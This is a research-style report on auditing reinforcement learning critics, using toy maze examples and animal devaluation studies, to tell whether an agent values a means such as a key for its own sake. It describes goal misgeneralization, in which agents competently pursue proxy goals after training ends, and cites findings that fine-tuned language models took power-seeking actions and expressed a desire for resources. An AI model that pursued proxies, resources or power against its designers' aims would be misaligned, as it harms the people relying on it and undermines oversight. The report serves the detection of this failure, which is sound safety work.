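# Using critic attribution to detect instrumental values that have become intrinsic

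## What does it mean for a trained agent to value a means for its own sake?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The designer decides what earns reward, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. Most of what a good agent does along the way earns none. A chess program scores no points for holding the centre of the board, but it will lose many games if it never learns that the centre is worth holding.

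Many training methods therefore add a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward lies ahead. Because the critic assigns values to situations that give no reward themselves, it is an obvious place to look for signs that an agent has come to value a means for its own sake. Attribution methods can be used to look for this fault. They divide a network's output into contributions from parts of its input, its internal features or other sources. Judging whether they work requires first defining the fault, which takes some vocabulary.

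### A key that pays nothing

A maze game with one key and one locked chest can serve as an example. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0. Opening the chest requires the key, gives a reward of 10, and ends the game. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which here consists of the maze's layout, the agent's position, and whether it holds the key. The *policy* (or actor) is the part of the agent that chooses its actions, usually by giving each possible move a probability.

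Reward that comes sooner counts for more. The *discount factor*, written γ and here set at 0.9, takes a tenth off a reward for every step of delay. If r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ for the one after it, and so on, the *return* is the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the *value* of a state is the average return that follows from it when a given policy picks the moves. The critic is a network trained to estimate this value. It takes in a state and puts out one number. For a policy that walks straight to the key and then to the chest, the correct numbers are easy to work out:

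| State | When the chest opens | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Key in hand, chest within reach | next move | 10 |
| Key in hand, chest a short walk away | third move | 8.1 |
| Key within reach, chest a short walk beyond it | fourth move | 7.29 |
| Chest present, but no key in hand or anywhere in the maze | never | 0 |
| Key in hand, but no chest in the maze | never | 0 |

Values depend on the policy as well as on the maze. If the agent's policy gets it lost half the time and otherwise has it open the chest on the third move, the value drops from 8.1 to 4.05.

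Holding the key can therefore make a difference of 8.1 in value, even in a maze where the key itself has never given any reward. This is how temporal-difference (TD) learning should work. It trains each estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, which carries the chest's reward of 10 back to the key. In an actor-critic method such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), the policy learns from the critic's estimates, so a critic that gave keys no value would be of little help to it. Since every working critic rates the key highly, a high rating alone doesn't show that the agent values keys for their own sake. An agent that pursues chests and an agent that pursues keys could have critics that agree on every maze with a chest. The last row is the important one for telling them apart, because the correct value there is 0 and a critic might output 6.

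### Means, ends and stand-ins

A standard way to distinguish means from ends in philosophy is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. At some point the chain reaches something that is good in itself, and everything earlier in the chain is good because of what comes later. In the maze, the chain is short. The key is good because it opens the chest, and the chest is good because it gives a reward of 10. The chain ends there because the designer wrote that reward into the game.

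A thing has *instrumental value* if it has value only because it leads to something else that is valued. The *intrinsic value* of a thing to a trained agent is the value it keeps for the agent when it no longer leads to reward. Philosophers mostly use the term for what is morally worth favouring, but here it describes only what the agent is disposed to rate highly or pursue, not whether those things are good.

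The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* states explicitly that one thing can have both intrinsic and instrumental value, which complicates an auditor's work. For example, a critic could reach the correct value of 8.1 by adding 6 for "there is a key in hand" and 2.1 for "there is a key in hand and a chest nearby". The sum is correct in every training maze, but if the chest is removed, the critic still adds 6 for the key.

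A *proxy* is a feature or goal that correlated with reward in training but is not what the designer rewarded. The key is a proxy that is also a means, because it opens the chest. If every chest in training had stood under a red lamp, the lamp would also be a proxy, even though it didn't help the agent open them. An agent might end up pursuing either the key or the lamp.

Intrinsic value is easy to confuse with "intrinsic reward", the reinforcement learning term for a bonus that an agent generates for itself to encourage exploration. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to the human habit of exploring merely to experience novelty, surprise or learning progress. *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (2021) contrasts such bonuses with "extrinsic" rewards like the score in a video game, and mentions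 a design that computes the bonus from the agent's error in predicting the effects of its own action. Such a bonus is part of the reward that training maximises, so if an agent receives one for opening a new room, the critic's value estimate should include it.

The other neighbouring case is a resource that the designer rewards directly. Designers often do this to speed up learning, because an agent rewarded for each key can start learning long before it finds a chest. If each key gives a reward of 1, a critic is correct to assign some value to a reachable key in a maze without chests, and any fault lies in the reward function. That fault can be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states: a common state that gives a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave, a means that gives −1, and an end that gives a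 large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. If the reward function wrongly gives M/20 at the means, and the agent takes a hundred steps on average to leave the common state, the full round trip yields roughly M/100 per step, while staying at the means yields M/20. The agent therefore stays at the means and receives a true reward of −1 on every step, which is the worst result possible in that world.

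Their general result concerns a faulty reward of the form (1 − β) × reward + β × value, up to rescaling, where β measures how far the faulty reward treats the means as an end. However small a minimum one sets for β, a large enough M and a slow enough common state make the best policy for the faulty reward the worst one for the true reward. The theorem covers only this toy world, and Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to fit the formula loosely at best. It is relevant to an audit because a reward function can come to reward keys without anyone having decided that it should. People consider later consequences when they choose, but a common way of learning a reward function from their choices assumes that they respond only to immediate reward. When the choices compare single steps, this method recovers the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. An auditor who finds that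 a critic assigns high value to useless keys should therefore read the reward function, or test the learned reward model, before attributing the problem to the agent.

### Where the value might sit

"The agent values keys" can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. It may mean that the critic's value estimate stays high when a key can no longer lead to reward. It may mean that the policy still takes detours to collect keys. If the agent has an explicit goal, it may mean that keys are part of that goal.

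Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes an idealised decision-maker whose goals are explicit. It has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a separate set of beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. The utility function contains the agent's "terminal" values, Yudkowsky's word for intrinsic ones. Its instrumental values are not stored separately but follow from its beliefs, and they change when those beliefs change. We could tell whether such an agent values keys intrinsically by checking whether its utility function includes them. A network trained with PPO need not contain a separate utility function. Its behaviour may come from many learned responses with no identifiable boundary between goals and beliefs.

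The critic may value a means for its own sake when the policy does not, or the reverse, because they are separately trained outputs that can learn different proxies, even where they share part of a network.

A value has become intrinsic if it persists when the route to reward is cut and the agent can observe the cut. This definition applies to both the critic and the policy, and it leaves aside the question of explicit goals. It resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who proposed to find out what is intrinsically good by imagining things existing in complete isolation. Here the isolation is done in practice, by taking the chests out of the maze.

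The clause about observing matters because an agent that doesn't yet know a means is useless can still have good reason to value it. In Yudkowsky's essay, a man who wants chocolate pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket, then takes them out again when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. Pocketing the keys before the broadcast was not evidence that he valued them for their own sake. Likewise, if half of all mazes contain a chest and the agent cannot see whether this one does, the correct value estimate for a key that would open a chest on the third move is 4.05, whether or not this maze contains one.

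The case is harder when the observation shows that the chest is missing but the network never learned to use that information. For the critic alone, the resulting estimate seems better described as an outdated prediction than as a value, since the critic is a predictor and can only be mistaken by predicting wrongly. The definition still counts the estimate as intrinsic value. This is coarse, but as long as training continues, the policy learns from the critic's estimates, and a mistaken estimate of 6 trains it to fetch keys as effectively as a correct one.

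### Goal misgeneralization

The worry about keys belongs to a wider class of failure called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) considers an agent trained to maximise a reward R and then placed in an environment unlike the ones it trained in. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. An agent that bumps into walls doesn't meet this definition because it has lost its competence. An agent that loses one step by picking up a spare key on its way to the chest doesn't meet it either, since it still earns nearly all the available reward.

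Langosco and colleagues give the vague phrase "appears to optimize" a formal meaning. They compare two explanations of a recorded path, one in which an agent pursuing some reward function produced it and one in which an unoptimized "device", a fixed rule for reacting to states, did. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by prior plausibility, and the policy counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation makes its paths more probable than the device explanation does. In a small grid world, where this can be computed, a policy that always walked to where the goal used to be was classified as an agent with probability 0.9999, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorised a route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, scored 0.07. In larger environments the computation becomes intractable and good priors are hard to find, so in practice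 people judge by watching the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this when they described agents that kept collecting keys well beyond the number of chests.

Low reward distinguishes misgeneralization from exploiting a badly written reward function, which earns the agent a high reward. An agent can misgeneralize and score badly on the reward that trained it even when the reward function is perfect.

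This is also why an auditor would want to find the problem early. During training R and R′ lead to the same behaviour, so the high score doesn't reveal the problem. The score falls only once the environment has changed, and by then a competent agent is already pursuing the wrong goal. Incompetence causes accidents, but an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach states as bad as its mistaken goal happens to favour. The failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but not later. Langosco and colleagues regard both conditions as common in complex tasks, but say that the two together do not guarantee the failure. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the real objective or that turn up more often. Keys are a good candidate, because the agent meets one before every chest it opens.

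### Is there a distinction to detect?

All of this assumes that means and ends can be told apart, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the distinction is confused. He compares values to genes. No genes are terminal, in the sense of being a payload passed on for its own sake, with other genes serving as instruments that help the organism reproduce. Yet genes so vital that they hardly ever change, such as those for chlorophyll, would look terminal, and treating them that way would even yield correct predictions, because other genes do evolve in ways that help to pass them on. These genes persist because they came first and later ones came to depend on them, so replacing them now would break too much. Ngo thinks human values grow in the same way. Early values give rise to strategies, which become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. We can describe the result by saying which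 goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, without a special class of ends.

One objection to the analogy is that many people do a job for decades without coming to love it, which is odd if strategies generally become values. Another is that people like some things the first time they try them, with no prior purpose. There also seems to be a real difference, whatever one calls it, between valuing something as a means and liking it for itself, since only the first depends on a belief about its effects. Someone who eats spinach only for health will stop on learning that it is unhealthy, but someone who likes the taste isn't relying on that belief.

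If Ngo is nevertheless right, "has the key become a terminal value?" is a bad question, and we should not expect a yes or no answer. The experiment is still useful, because it tests how much the key's value depends on the chest by removing the chest and measuring how far that value falls. A fall from 8.1 to 0 means that the value depended entirely on the chest, and a fall from 8.1 to 6 means that most of it no longer does. Ngo's own terms, power over other goals and ease of replacement, describe much the same thing.

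The philosopher Sara Aronowitz raises a different difficulty with the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, became an atheist, and still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. Masha no longer says or feels anything that gives weight to the rule against mixing them, but the old value survives in how she divides up her options. It can change what she eats, since a different question might have led to a different lunch. In reinforcement learning terms, Aronowitz says, an agent's values lie partly in its reward and partly in its *state space*, the set of distinctions it draws between situations. She argues that people's distinctions come from habit, language and personal history as well as from current reward, so they don't merely reflect what the person wants now.

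She allows that one can for some artificial agents. If a designer fixes the reward first and then picks the state space that serves it best, the state space adds nothing of its own. A deep network is closer to Masha's position than to that designed agent's, because it learns its own distinctions during training and may keep them after the circumstances that made them useful have gone.

If Aronowitz is right, an audit of the critic still has a narrower question to answer. Suppose the critic's estimate for a key drops to 0 as soon as the chests disappear. The network may still classify every maze mainly by where its keys are, and the policy may act on that classification. Attribution applied to the critic's output would be a poor way to detect this, since it explains the critic's estimate, which is correct.

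## How can a critic go on valuing something that no longer leads to reward?

A critic that outputs 6 for a useless key has made a prediction error. Temporal-difference (TD) learning removes prediction errors, so such a value shouldn't last. When it does, this is partly because TD learning stores little about where a value came from, and partly because a neural network generalizes its estimates to situations that weren't in its training.

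### Three states and a chest

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, give the simplest form of the update. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the estimate for s changes as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate and one made a step later with more information. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the update removes. No reward can follow once the game is over, so V is 0 at that point.

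Suppose the agent passes through three states: in A it has just taken the key, in B it is one step nearer the chest, and in C it is beside the chest and opens it with its next move. Every estimate starts at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. In the first episode (one run of the game from start to finish), the estimates for A and B don't change, because the moves out of them earn no reward and lead to states whose estimates are still 0. Opening the chest raises C's estimate to 5, halfway from 0 to the reward of 10. In the second episode, B's estimate rises to 2.25, halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A's estimate first rises in the third episode.

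| After episode | A: key just taken | B: one step nearer | C: beside the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| In the limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The move out of A always earns 0, so all of A's value comes from the estimate for B, which comes from the estimate for C. At the end of training, the critic holds only these three numbers. If the agent could instead sell the key for 8.1 with its next move, the estimate for A would also be 8.1, so we can't tell from the number alone that the value came from a chest.

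Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) call this *caching* in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. The learner stores a "scalar summary" of each situation's long-run value, without recording the particular outcome. They contrast this with *tree search*, in which the learner stores which states lead to which and calculates values when it needs them. If the stored states no longer include the chest, the learner's next calculation gives the key a value of 0.

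Caching values takes much less memory than modeling the transitions between states. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TD learning stores one number for each of S states, while an explicit estimate of the transitions takes S² numbers. For 1,000 states, that is a thousand numbers versus a million. But cached values are slow to adjust when an outcome loses its value. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), Gillan, Otto and colleagues found that people who relied less on model-based learning were more likely to keep responding for outcomes that had lost their value.

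Suppose the chest in the example stops giving reward after training, and several episodes that start beside it bring the estimate for C down to 0. The estimate for A is still 8.1. On the next walk from A, the step to B doesn't change it, because B's estimate is still 9, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 leaves no error to correct. B's estimate falls to 4.5 later in that walk, but A's doesn't begin to fall until the walk after that, when it drops to about 6.1.

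### From mazes with chests to mazes without

In that example the agent returns to states it already knows, but an auditor who takes the chest out of the maze creates a new state. A critic that kept a table with one entry per state would have a separate entry for "key in hand, no chest", still at its starting value of 0. So caching alone doesn't explain the fault, at least when the state description includes the chest.

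A neural critic computes every estimate from the same weights instead of storing separate entries, so what it learns in one maze affects its output in others. Let k be 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the maze has a chest and 0 otherwise. For an agent at A's distance from the chest, the correct rule is 8.1kc. If every training maze has a chest, c is always 1, so 8.1k fits just as well. So does 6k + 2.1kc, the earlier split into 6 and 2.1. Training therefore provides no signal that would make the key's value depend on the chest.

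For a very simple critic, we can work out which rule training would pick. Suppose the critic multiplies k by one weight and kc by another, adds the results, and starts with both weights at 0. The two inputs are equal in every training maze, so each update changes both weights by the same amount, and they finish at 4.05 each. The key therefore keeps half its value when there is no chest. We can't work out the answer as neatly for a deep network, because it depends largely on how easily the network can detect a chest in its input and which feature it learned to use first.

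Adding a few mazes without chests may not be enough. If the critic is wrong by 8.1 in one training state out of a thousand, that error adds only about 0.07 to its mean squared error, which could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary errors of a half-trained network.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a related result for policies. It calls a training level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so the level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy. Suppose returns are scaled between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If at most a fraction ε of training levels are distinguishing, then at least one accepted policy pursues the proxy on every level and does badly once distinguishing levels become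 common.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In the grid-world experiments, training sometimes did find one. One example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works as a proxy. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned to pursue the proxy. Agents did better when an adversary chose levels where their return fell far short of the best possible, although some still misgeneralized.

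### The case that further training removes the value

A good objection is that the agent described so far has had little or no chance to learn that keys can be useless. If it keeps training in mazes without chests, every unrewarded step will produce a negative TD error, and the updates will lower the critic's value estimate to zero.

The speed depends on what happens after the agent holds the key. Take a learning rate of 0.1. If the episode ends unpaid on the next move, the target is 0, so each update multiplies the value by 0.9 and halves it in about 7 updates. If the agent merely waits in the same state, the target is 0.9 times the old estimate. The update is then

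V ← V + 0.1(0.9V − V) = 0.99V

and halving takes about 69 updates. Correction is slower here because the false estimate forms part of its own target, and only the discount wears it down. The same happens if the agent wanders among several states that the critic overvalues equally. With a discount factor of 0.99 in place of 0.9, halving the value by waiting would take nearly 700 updates.

Even the slower rates are fast for reinforcement learning, where training runs often last millions of steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, a residual value of 6 falls below 0.1 within 39 updates if episodes end and within 408 if the agent waits. The error also tends to correct itself, because an agent that overvalues keys will fetch them and so keep visiting the states where the estimate is wrong.

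The objection seems right to me for a critic that stores its values in a table and an agent that keeps visiting the relevant states. TD learning then converges on the true values, so the critic goes on valuing something that no longer leads to reward only until its estimates catch up. A critic can keep the value for longer only if something prevents the correction or undoes it.

### When the correction fails to arrive

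The simplest reason a critic can go on valuing something that no longer leads to reward is that training has stopped. Developers commonly freeze an agent's weights before deploying it, so TD errors no longer update them. A PPO agent doesn't need its critic to act, so if training with the critic led the policy to seek keys, the policy can keep seeking them even after the critic is removed.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume a frozen agent for this reason, and add that continued training might correct an agent too late. They mention an agent that had learned to chop down trees. It was still learning when the problem appeared, but it felled every tree before it learned to leave some so that others could grow.

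Correction also fails if the agent never reaches the states where its estimates are wrong. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a simulated TD agent whose estimates late in training were close to optimal around its usual route, but which had still not learned the values of distant states it rarely or never visited. If every training maze has a chest, an agent's attraction to keys can't lead it to the states where its estimates are wrong.

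The third obstacle can persist even while the agent visits the right states and the weights are still changing. Updates in mazes without chests lower the weight on "key in hand", but updates in ordinary mazes raise it again. A network that has learned a feature for "key and chest together" can value the key correctly in both kinds of maze. If its features don't separate the two kinds, it will learn a single compromise value for the key, about 7.3 if one maze in ten has no chest.

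Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) observed something like this in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. They simulated an agent moving at random in a space with two rooms separated by a wall it couldn't cross. Only the lower room contained a reward, so the correct value everywhere in the upper room was 0. They trained critics on 100 recorded paths covering both rooms, using the agent's coordinates as input.

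The TD critic gave positive value to states in the upper room, even well away from the wall. Points on either side of the wall have similar coordinates, and the network fitted the sudden drop in value between them badly. TD learning then used the inflated estimates near the wall as targets for states further into the room. When Penedones and colleagues trained the critic directly on the returns the agent received, the error stayed close to the wall.

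They also analysed a chain of states whose correct values are all 0, but in which the critic must give the first state a positive value. TD learning converges to values whose error shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from the first state, and this factor approaches 1 as the discount factor approaches 1. If the agent moves away from the first state with probability 0.4 and towards it with probability 0.6, the error five steps away is 21% of the error at the first state when the discount factor is 0.9, and 80% when it is 0.99.

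In both examples, as with the key, two situations look alike to the network but differ sharply in value, although neither example involves a resource that has become useless. They also show that zero-reward experience in the right place doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. An auditor who finds residual value therefore has reason to ask how often the agent met useless keys in training, as well as whether it met any.

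### Acquired incentives in animals

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) reviews evidence that animals come to treat some learned signals as ends. He distinguishes innate incentives, such as food, from "acquired incentives", which start out neutral and gain value through learning. One way this happens is *conditioned reinforcement*. For example, rats that have seen a light before receiving food will later press a lever that produces only the light.

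The rats may press the lever for the light only because they still expect it to bring food. So in a 2005 experiment, Parkinson and colleagues made the food unattractive before the lever test by pairing the sugar solution with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed for the light. Rigoli concludes that they valued the light in itself, and he cites a 2008 study with supporting results.

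A longer chain gives more striking results. In work Rescorla published in 1980, animals learned that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone. Experiments with electric shocks found much the same. Animals stopped reacting to the first signal after repeated exposure to it without shocks, but they still reacted to the second signal, which had only ever preceded the first. We would expect this from caching, just as A in the maze kept its value of 8.1 after C had fallen to 0 because nothing had yet updated A.

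Rigoli explains conditioned reinforcement in two steps. The signal first acquires a cached value through a process like TD learning, and that value then enters the reward function the animal uses to plan. He considers the objection that cached values by definition can't be part of a reward function, and replies that this would rule out learned rewards from the start.

The second step has no counterpart in a standard actor-critic agent, because the game supplies the reward and a high estimate for keys doesn't add to it. The animal evidence therefore supports the claim that a learned value can outlive its source, but it supports less strongly the claim that a critic's estimate will become a lasting goal. The closest counterpart in machine learning is a reward function learned from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues showed that such a function can absorb the value people anticipate.

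Researchers also disagree about how long acquired incentives last. If a signal keeps appearing without any innate reward, animals gradually stop working for it, as the TD calculation predicts. One interpretation of this process, called *extinction*, is that the signal has lost its value. But in ordinary classical conditioning, an extinguished response can return when the animal moves to a different chamber or after time has passed. This suggests that the value may remain, and that the animal may have learned only that the signal doesn't predict reward in that place or at that time. Rigoli thinks this might also apply to acquired incentives, but says that nobody has established whether it does.

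Depending on which reading is right, a retrained critic might stop valuing useless keys altogether, or it might learn an exception for the kind of maze without chests it was retrained on and still overvalue keys in mazes that look different. Testing it only in the retraining mazes wouldn't show which had happened.

### Would trained networks come to value useful subgoals?

Ngo and colleagues argue that networks may learn to pursue what was useful in training. They assume that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on many tasks could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources. They compare this with human evolution, which produced a desire for social approval because approval tended to go with reproductive success.

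Training on more varied tasks is the obvious remedy for an accidental proxy, such as a red lamp above every chest, because the lamp will soon appear without a reward. It helps less with resources, which are useful in most tasks. The correlation with reward doesn't have to be perfect either. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a policy could learn a goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where pursuing it doesn't lead to reward.

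The argument is about what a policy pursues, and their definition of a goal doesn't separate means from ends. They count a policy as having a goal if it internally represents outcomes and predictions and consistently uses them to choose actions that it predicts will bring about certain outcomes. In an endnote they say that "consistently" could be read strictly, as requiring the policy to pursue the outcome even when it isn't useful. Only that reading matches intrinsic value.

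One can object that fetching a spare key delays the chest's reward, so training that includes spare keys should teach the policy when to leave them alone. Whether it does will depend on how often spare keys appear and how long fetching them delays the reward, since training puts little pressure on an agent to stop wasting a single step.

The evidence is uneven. Ngo and colleagues describe their work as a position paper that is mainly conceptual analysis. For the first step, that policies learn goals correlated with reward, they cite the key-collecting agents of Langosco and colleagues. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so almost every key was worth collecting, and keys outnumbered chests only in the test. The experiment demonstrates this step directly, though in a toy game and at the level of behaviour.

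Evidence also suggests that networks represent the relevant outcomes. Researchers have found individual neurons in an agent trained to play Capture the Flag that responded when an opponent took its flag, and human chess concepts such as king safety in the chess program AlphaZero. But a network can represent king safety without valuing it for its own sake. In 2024, Ngo and colleagues still considered it an open question how far such policies plan towards internal goals.

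There is less evidence that agents go on to pursue widely useful things when those things are useless. Ngo and colleagues cite findings that language models fine-tuned to maximise reward in text games took the most power-seeking actions, and that larger models with more reinforcement learning expressed more desire to acquire resources. An agent that wanted resources only as a means could produce both results. Showing that an agent values a resource for its own sake requires a test in which the resource is no longer useful. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a prompted language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model picked up a key in 17% of runs with no door to open, but in that test they measured its behaviour, not a critic's estimates.

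## What in a critic's output would tell intrinsic value from instrumental value?

A critic is easier to test than a policy, because it puts out a number for any state and nobody has to wait for the agent to act. An auditor can take a maze, remove the chest, and read off what the key is still worth. Let k be 1 if the agent holds a key and 0 if the maze contains no key. Let c be 1 if the agent can reach a chest and 0 if it can't. V(k, c) is the critic's output for the maze in that condition, with everything else the same. The *cut-route comparison* takes two differences between these outputs:

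useful value = V(1, 1) − V(0, 1)

residual value = V(1, 0) − V(0, 0)

The useful value is what the key adds to the critic's output when the key can lead to reward, and the residual value is what it adds when it can't. Subtracting V(0, 0) removes errors unrelated to keys. For example, a critic that outputs 3 for every maze without a chest is wrong about those mazes, but its residual value for the key is 0.

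### Three critics with the same training record

Suppose every training maze has either both objects or neither. With both, the agent holds the key beside the chest and the correct value is 10. With neither, the correct value is 0. At least three simple critics get both kinds of maze right:

| Critic | V(0, 0) | V(1, 1) | V(0, 1) | V(1, 0) | Useful value | Residual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
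| 10kc | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5k + 5c | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10k | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only 10kc is correct in all four conditions. A simple critic with one weight for k and one for c would learn 5k + 5c, for the same reason that the earlier critic split the key's value evenly between its two weights. The critic 10k does not depend on the chest.

An auditor needs both differences. The useful value can't separate the correct critic from 10k, because it is 10 for both. A residual value of 0 isn't enough either, because a critic that computed 10c, which gives the key no credit even beside a chest, would also have one. Subtracting the residual value from the useful value shows how much of the key's value depends on the chest, which is 10 for the correct critic and 0 for the other two in the table. Separating the critics is harder for an attribution method that looks only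 at mazes with both objects, because all three outputs are identical there.

The comparison also requires that the mazes with k = 0 contain no key at all. If a chest is present and a key lies on the floor within reach, the correct value in the earlier example is 7.29, compared with 8.1 with the key in hand. The difference of 0.81 measures only the saved step. In a maze without a chest, a critic that overvalues keys will probably overvalue the one on the floor too, so the residual will be too small.

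### Devaluation experiments

The experiments by Rescorla and Parkinson described earlier made a food unattractive to see whether learned signals would keep their value. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have also used this method, *outcome devaluation*, to test actions. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive while the lever is absent, then returns the lever. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that the lever delivers nothing in this last stage so that the rat can't learn anything new from it. If the rat had been pressing to get the food, it should now press less.

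Adams (1982) found that moderately trained rats stopped pressing a lever for sucrose after the experimenter paired the sucrose with illness. Rats with much longer training kept pressing, a result for which *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto) cites Dickinson (1985). *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) mentions a long series of replications. In this report's terms, pressing the lever had little residual value after moderate training and a good deal after long training.

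Repetition does not necessarily turn means into ends. Dickinson thought that overtraining has its effect because the animal no longer sees reward change as its own pressing changes, not because of the amount of training. A schedule that ties pressing to reward only loosely can have the same effect after little training. The toy critics fit this account well. A million more mazes with both objects would leave 10k as accurate as before, while one maze with a key and no chest would show an error of 10.

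The overtraining effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed less for alcohol when they had just had access to it, even after at least 100 training sessions, although individual animals varied.

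The effect has been even harder to reproduce in people. Tricomi and colleagues found it in 2009 with 31 participants who pressed keys for snacks. Those trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those trained for one day didn't. De Wit and colleagues then failed to produce the effect in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day did.

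Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that some participants in earlier work who seemed to be acting from habit may still have wanted the snack. In their new data, participants who kept pressing tended to rate the supposedly devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, and their reanalysis of two of the snack experiments showed the same pattern. The correlations were modest (0.32 in the new data), so this probably isn't the whole explanation. But it shows an auditor how a failed manipulation can look like a persistent value. The equivalent failure with a critic is that the network doesn't register that a chest is missing, and the value estimate alone won't reveal this.

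Devaluation lowers the value of the end but leaves the route to it intact, while the cut-route comparison removes the route. Devaluation would be an unfair test for most critics. If the designer changes the chest's reward from 10 to 0 and the maze looks the same, a frozen critic receives the same input and must give the same output, even if it valued keys purely instrumentally. Removing the chest would at least change the input.

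### The reward implied by a residual

A residual of 5 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The Bellman equation helps here. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* puts it in words, the value of a choice is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Rearranging the equation gives the reward that would make a critic's estimates correct:

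implied reward = V(now) − γV(next)

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses the same rearrangement to recover a reward function from recorded behaviour, and calls the result the "Bellman-implied reward".

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0 to an empty maze and 5 to holding a useless key, and the agent holds the key forever. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. The critic therefore values the key as if holding it gave a reward of 0.5 at every step, since 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … adds up to 5. For the critic 10k, the implied reward is 1 per step.

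This conversion depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 5 implies only 0.05 per step, so auditors shouldn't compare residuals directly between agents with different discount factors.

In mazes with a chest, the correct values were 8.1 just after taking the key and 9 one step later, so the implied reward for carrying the key is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. A critic that is right in every maze with a chest and has a residual of 5 in mazes without one therefore behaves as if carrying a key gave a reward of 0.5 per step, but only when there is no chest to open. That would be an odd goal for an agent, and the pattern makes more sense if the critic has, in effect, failed to take the missing chest into account.

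### Wanting a key and expecting a chest

The figure of 0.5 depended on assuming that the agent keeps the key and nothing else happens. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how much work such assumptions do: values and rewards correspond one to one once the policy, the discount factor and the transitions (the chances of moving from each state to each other state) are fixed. Without fixed transitions, the Bellman equation

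V(s) = r(s) + γ × expected V(next state)

leaves open how much of a value comes from the reward r and how much from what the agent expects to happen next.

A value of 5 can arise in at least two ways. If the key gives a reward of 0.5 per step and no chest ever appears, the value is 5. If the key gives no reward but each move has a 1 in 11 chance of opening a chest, the value is also 5, because 10/11 + 10/11 × 0.9 × 5 = 5. We can label these two accounts of the same number *wanting the key* and *expecting a chest*. Mixtures of the two can also produce a value of 5.

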